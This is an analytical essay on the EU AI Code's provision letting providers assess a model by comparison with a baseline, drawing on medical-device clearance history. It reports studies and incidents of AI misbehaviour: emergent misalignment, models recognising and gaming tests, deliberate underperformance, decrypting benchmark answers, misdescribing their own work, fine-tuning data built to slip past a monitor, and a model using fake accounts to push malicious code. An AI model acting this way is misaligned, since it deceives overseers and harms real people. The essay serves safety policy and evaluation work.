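A provider can follow Appendix 2.2 of the EU Code in good faith, record every score correctly and still release a model that is more dangerous than its baseline. The tests may miss a bad tendency or understate an ability. Even with perfect tests, small permitted increases can add up, the provider may have been wrong to accept the baseline, and a cheap model may reach far more people.

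### Equal abilities, worse behaviour

Training can change what a model tends to do without changing what it can do. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the models then encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans, subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call such a model misaligned, meaning it tends to act against what its developers or users intend.

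An ordinary safety test that counts refusals could miss this because, according to the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. The cause was also subtle. Training on secure code did not produce misalignment, and training on insecure code mostly did not when users had asked for that code and explained why they wanted it.

The size of the effect is disputed. A reader commenting under *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* finds the rates unremarkable, pointing out that the original researchers' cleanest replication, on the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, gave misaligned answers only 4 to 5 percent of the time, and that a later paper got 6 percent. A 6 percent rate would still matter a great deal in a product with millions of users, and a short check could miss it. A tester who asks 20 suitable questions has a 29 percent chance (0.94^20)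 of seeing no bad answer, and needs 49 questions to bring that below 5 percent.

A provider that screens its training data and finds nothing wrong has only weak evidence that two models have the same tendencies. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested one such screen at Anthropic. The researchers had Claude write fine-tuning examples meant to make a small research model misaligned and also get past a monitor like the ones the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, and the monitor is only one of several defences, so the result doesn't show that this happens by accident. The paper also cites earlier work in which harmless-looking biographical facts were enough to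 cause broad misalignment.

Related accidents do happen. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing training examples with an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and would resort to blackmail in a contrived test. The main cause was the "teacher", an earlier model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

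Traits can even pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, describes models that picked up violent tendencies from another model's data, although the data contained no references to violence. Engels and Nanda describe this transfer as occurring between models that share the same initial weights, which makes it a particular concern for model families. If the baseline model produced the data, the new model inherits a fault that the baseline already had, and the comparison is still correct. The comparison is wrong if the data came from a third model, such as an unreleased one that nobody has assessed.

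A model can also show a bad tendency during a capability test without lowering its score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A score for this exercise would normally record only whether the model found the data. If the test had consisted of only five runs, even someone who read every transcript would have had a 31 percent chance of seeing no such actions.

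The third criterion in Appendix 2.2 of the EU Code addresses this problem. It covers differences in propensities if they are known and the provider could reasonably foresee that they would raise the risk. What counts as foreseeable has changed. The results of the insecure-code experiments surprised experts who were surveyed before publication. At that time, a provider could honestly have said that it did not expect narrow training to have broad effects. It can hardly say so now, and should test the behaviour of any model that has had training its baseline did not have.

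### Tests that understate the new model

Write c(m) for a model's true ability, s(m) for its score on the same scale and u(m) for the part of its ability that the test misses, so that s(m) = c(m) − u(m). The new model then scores no higher than the baseline whenever

c(new) − c(reference) ≤ u(new) − u(reference).

If the test understates both models' risk equally, the errors cancel, which is an advantage of comparing models over measuring each one separately. The comparison fails only if the test understates the new model's risk more than the baseline's.

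At present that direction is more likely, because newer models are better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. Anthropic, which looks for this awareness inside its models, linked it to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, according to figures quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. So a baseline from before July 2025 and a new model from late 2026 may react quite differently to the same test.

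It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one from a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative. peralice took a coding task with a tempting shortcut and added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

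| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model behaved better with or without the added line, but the line doubled its lead from 23 points to 46. If a third model took the shortcut 20 percent of the time in both conditions (an invented figure), Fable 5.2 would look much safer than that model with the line but would be clearly worse without it.

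Models can also behave worse in tests. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose moved its success rate substantially in one direction, and an incorrect description moved it in the other. This fits the smaller experiment, where the added line revealed both that the model was being tested and why. A provider therefore can't apply one standard correction for test awareness, because the error depends on what each model believes the test is for.

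Even experts with good access disagree about particular cases. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI differ over whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they are better at recognizing tests.

These studies measured behaviour, but a model that deliberately did badly on a test of *ability* would distort a comparison more directly. The coding specialist in the earlier example scored 57 on cyber against the baseline's 48. If it deliberately failed one in five of the tasks it could solve, it would score about 46 and pass. In 2025, Anthropic argued that underperforming would seldom help a misaligned model, because the company uses weaker models less. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), arguing that a low score might help such a model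 avoid detection or mislead researchers about longer-term trends. The reference-model provision strengthens METR's point, because a low score can also exempt a model from outside testing.

A light-weight benchmark is more vulnerable to these problems than a full evaluation, partly because a model can easily recognise it. A set of a thousand questions about viruses has an obvious purpose, whereas a tester can hide the purpose of a long, realistic task. Many such benchmarks are also public. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Decrypting the answers raises a model's score, so it distorts a comparison most if the baseline model does it and the new model does not.

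Automatic grading is another weakness, because nobody has to read the answers. When Fable 5.2 seemed to almost never cheat on a different set of tests, peralice skimmed the few runs the grader had flagged and assumed they were grader errors. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. In a full evaluation, testers have time to read the answers closely. They can also fine-tune the model on the task, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose, and try the model in settings that don't look like tests.

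The Code deals with deliberate underperformance better than the term "light-weight" benchmarks suggests. Its elicitation standards also apply to these benchmarks, and they require techniques that minimise deception during tests. But the more a provider does to rule out deliberate underperformance, the less light-weight the benchmark becomes. The Code also lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a source of systemic risk. If a provider finds that its new model recognises tests much more often than the baseline model did, it should treat that as a relevant difference, even if the new model scores lower on every benchmark.

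### Two points at a time

The small increases that the EU Code permits can add up along a chain of comparisons. At 2 points per step, five steps allow an increase of 10 points. Measurement errors could have added up in the same way under California's drafts.

Small increases in a model's success rate can add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose an attack has ten stages and a model succeeds at each with a probability of 80 percent. It completes the attack 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). At 82 percent per stage, it completes the attack 14 percent of the time, which a provider might fairly call a minor increase. After five such 2-point increases, the model succeeds at each stage 90 percent of the time and completes the attack 35 percent of the time.

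Suppose a fully assessed model scores 48 on cyber, the tolerance is 2 points, and each of five successors scores 2 points higher than the last. If the provider compares each successor with the model just before it, all five fall within the tolerance, even though the fifth scores 58. To prevent this, the provider can compare every model with the same fixed baseline, or the rules can bar any model that qualified by comparison from serving as a baseline.

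| Successor | Score | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the original | Exempt models barred as baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Passes | Passes | Passes against the original |
| 2 | 52 | Passes | Fails | Needs a full assessment |
| 3 | 54 | Passes | Fails | Passes against successor 2 |
| 4 | 56 | Passes | Fails | Needs a full assessment |
| 5 | 58 | Passes | Fails | Passes against successor 4 |

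With no safeguard, all five pass, and the last is stronger than the coding specialist that scored 57 and failed outright. A fixed baseline limits the total increase to 2 points, but it soon becomes useless to a provider whose models keep improving. The bar allows continued improvement if the provider finds the risks of successors 2 and 4 acceptable, and it keeps every model at most 2 points above a fully assessed one. The bar is probably the better rule, and the strict reading of Appendix 2.1 would require it, but it works only if each full assessment judges the model on its own merits.

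### The long record of medical devices

The United States has applied a similar rule to medical devices for decades. Most devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have qualified this way, so chains of predicates are often long.

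*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors, and the chains ran back about seven generations on average. Of the 74 meshes with usable records, 52 had an ancestor sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that such devices were safe and effective. For the rest, the records ended before reaching a device that old. The public files held no clinical data for any of the 11 meshes in the network that had more than 100 descendants each.

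Three of the ancestors were later recalled for design or material flaws that caused serious and irreversible harm. By then they had been on the market for three to five years, long enough for other manufacturers to cite them. Twelve of the 74 new meshes, or 16 percent, descended from at least one of the three, and the recalled device was on average only three generations back. Zargar and Carr did not establish that the twelve had inherited the flaws, so 16 percent is only the share that could have.

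The pre-1976 meshes resemble the AI models released before July 2025, which can serve as baselines under the EU Code without being assessed under it. New meshes rarely cited the oldest devices directly. They cited predicates about four and a half years old on average, and the oldest devices lay further back in the chain. AI models follow one another much faster. A provider that released a model every four months and compared each one with the last would go through seven generations in 28 months.

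An important advantage of the EU rule over the American one is that the loss of a baseline starts the six-month deadline for every model that relied on it. Under the American rule, the descendants of a recalled mesh could stay on sale.

Comparing a product to a mix of baselines can also hide risks. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) describe a metal hip implant, the ASR XL, whose manufacturer matched different features to different predicates (previously cleared devices). Each feature had an acceptable record, so the combination went on sale without clinical testing. The implant shed particles and was recalled.

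The EU Code allows something similar, because a provider may use a different baseline for each risk. Suppose a new model hacks as well as model A and can work unsupervised for as long as model B. The provider compares it with A for cyber offence and with B for loss of control. But A could not work alone for long and B could not hack, so neither comparison shows what a model with both abilities might do. The third criterion should prevent this mistake, since the new model is known to work alone for longer than A, and that affects cyber risk. The provider must also judge whether the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable, which gives it another chance to catch the mistake.

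### A baseline accepted on weak grounds

A comparison with a baseline is only as sound as the decision to accept that baseline. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument behind this rating in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

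The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was fairly light. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it. The report was not an assessment under the EU Code, though a provider would probably rely on much the same evidence for one.

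How well the acceptance of a baseline model carries over to another model depends on why the baseline was accepted. Limited capability is a reason that carries over well to a weaker sibling, provided the scores are right. Jurkovic and colleagues found this reason the most convincing, and it also best suits a reference-model provision. A filter carries over if the provider installs it on the new model and checks that it works there. Alignment training carries over worst, because a separate training run can produce different tendencies. A provider should therefore record why it accepted the baseline and check each reason against the new model, rather than only comparing scores.

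Other reviews and disclosures from 2026 show how uncertain the original acceptance can be:

- In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. The model had outgrown the relevant tests, and the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.
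- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
- Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers (automated filters) that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then revised an earlier judgment about chemical and biological risk for the worse.

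If a provider had compared a sibling with a baseline during such a gap, the comparison might have been accurate, because both models had the same faulty filter. Until someone discovered the gap, there would have been no reasonable grounds to disqualify the baseline. Doubts about an early warning threshold might not be enough to disqualify it either, since a model can cross such a threshold and still pose an acceptable risk.

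The Code does exclude baselines that are *known* to be bad, and evidence from medical devices suggests that this exclusion is very important. Under 510(k), a manufacturer may get a new device cleared by comparing it to one that has had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices cleared this way were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a Class I recall themselves. Some of this large difference may come from product types that are hard to make safely.

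Skipping outside tests of the sibling models also removes a chance to discover that accepting the baseline model was a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that three related models share a dangerous ability and that each outside evaluation has a 60 percent chance of finding it. If the evaluations are independent, the chance that testing all three finds it is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94 percent. Testing only the largest leaves a 40 percent chance that all three go on sale with the ability undetected.

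Barring exempt models from serving as baselines is meant to prevent chains of comparisons, but full assessments can also bring these back. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from experience with the company's earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable as one argument among several, but the more an assessment depends on it, the less independent the new baseline is of the old ones. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

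### The same risk per use, many more users

Two models can be equally dangerous each time someone uses them and still cause very different amounts of harm. If r(m) is the expected harm per use and n(m) the number of uses, the total is

R(m) = n(m) × r(m).

Benchmark scores are evidence only about r. Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline takes a seriously harmful action once in every 10 million tasks and handles 5 million tasks a day, so it takes one such action every two days. A sibling that is half as likely to do so on each task, but cheap enough to handle 200 million tasks a day, takes ten a day. The earlier example of a cheap model that finds software flaws involved a single attacker who could afford more attempts, but this increase in harm doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions.

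However, a widely used sibling may take over tasks that the baseline would otherwise have handled. If the sibling is twice as safe per task and all its tasks would otherwise have gone to the baseline, it halves the harm from those tasks. Total risk rises only if the sibling adds enough new tasks to outweigh its greater safety, which here means handling more than two tasks for every one it takes from the baseline. This is plausible because cheap models often make new products possible.

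The EU Code recognises in general terms that wider use can increase risk. It describes some systemic risks as "reach-dependent", and under its recitals on precaution, providers should take current adoption rates into account when they identify risks. A provider that expects 40 times the baseline's traffic therefore has good reason to think the risk may be higher, and the third criterion requires it to consider such reasons. But use often grows after release, and Appendix 2.2 does not require the provider to repeat the comparison when that happens. A sensible provider would decide in advance what level of use will trigger a new comparison.

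### What the third criterion can catch

A changed tendency or a hidden ability counts under the third criterion only if someone has found it or has good reason to suspect it. Finding it requires reading transcripts, trying the model in realistic settings and checking how often it recognises a test. The Code requires some of this, because the provider must still carry out open-ended testing of every model. But the provider doesn't have to use outside evaluators, so the only people certain to look are its own staff, and it benefits if they find nothing.

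Wider use is much easier to spot, because the provider needs only a sales forecast before release and a count of users afterwards. But the safety team may never ask for these figures.

Unlike the other failures, gradual increases in capability and a badly chosen baseline can't be caught by the third criterion, however carefully it is applied. Each model in a chain really is only slightly stronger than the one before, and a sibling with a faulty filter is no worse than a baseline with the same fault. Protection against these failures has to come from the rules on baselines in Appendix 2.1, which deserve at least as much of the AI Office's attention as the benchmark scores.

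### Full assessments have many of the same faults

Full evaluations share these problems. A model that recognises tests can mislead them too, and the METR reviews criticised assessments far more thorough than a set of light-weight benchmarks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether companies have merely trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If these points are right, a full assessment of loss of control may add less certainty than its cost suggests.

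Medical device recalls don't show that the comparison route is more dangerous either. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. The FDA reserves full approval for riskier devices, so this doesn't mean that full review makes a device less safe. But it does show that substantial risk remains after a demanding review, and that a lighter route can work tolerably well for inherently less dangerous products.

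Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage shows that comparisons can also be done well. It extended its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 to later models within a defined scope, including Opus 4.1. METR saw unpublished information about the differences between the two models and agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within that scope. Anthropic therefore had an outside check on the comparison without having to build the whole case again.

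The best argument for the provision is that it frees effort for testing stronger models. In the example of the three related models, three outside evaluations of the largest one would also have a 94 percent chance of finding the shared ability, if the teams used sufficiently different methods. The chance might be even higher, because a dangerous ability is usually easiest to see in the strongest model. These evaluations would miss a fault that only a smaller model has, such as a bad tendency from its own fine-tuning, so a short behavioural check of each smaller model would still be worthwhile. But the Code does not require a provider to spend what it saves on testing its largest model. If the provider keeps the money, the family gets one outside evaluation per risk instead of three.
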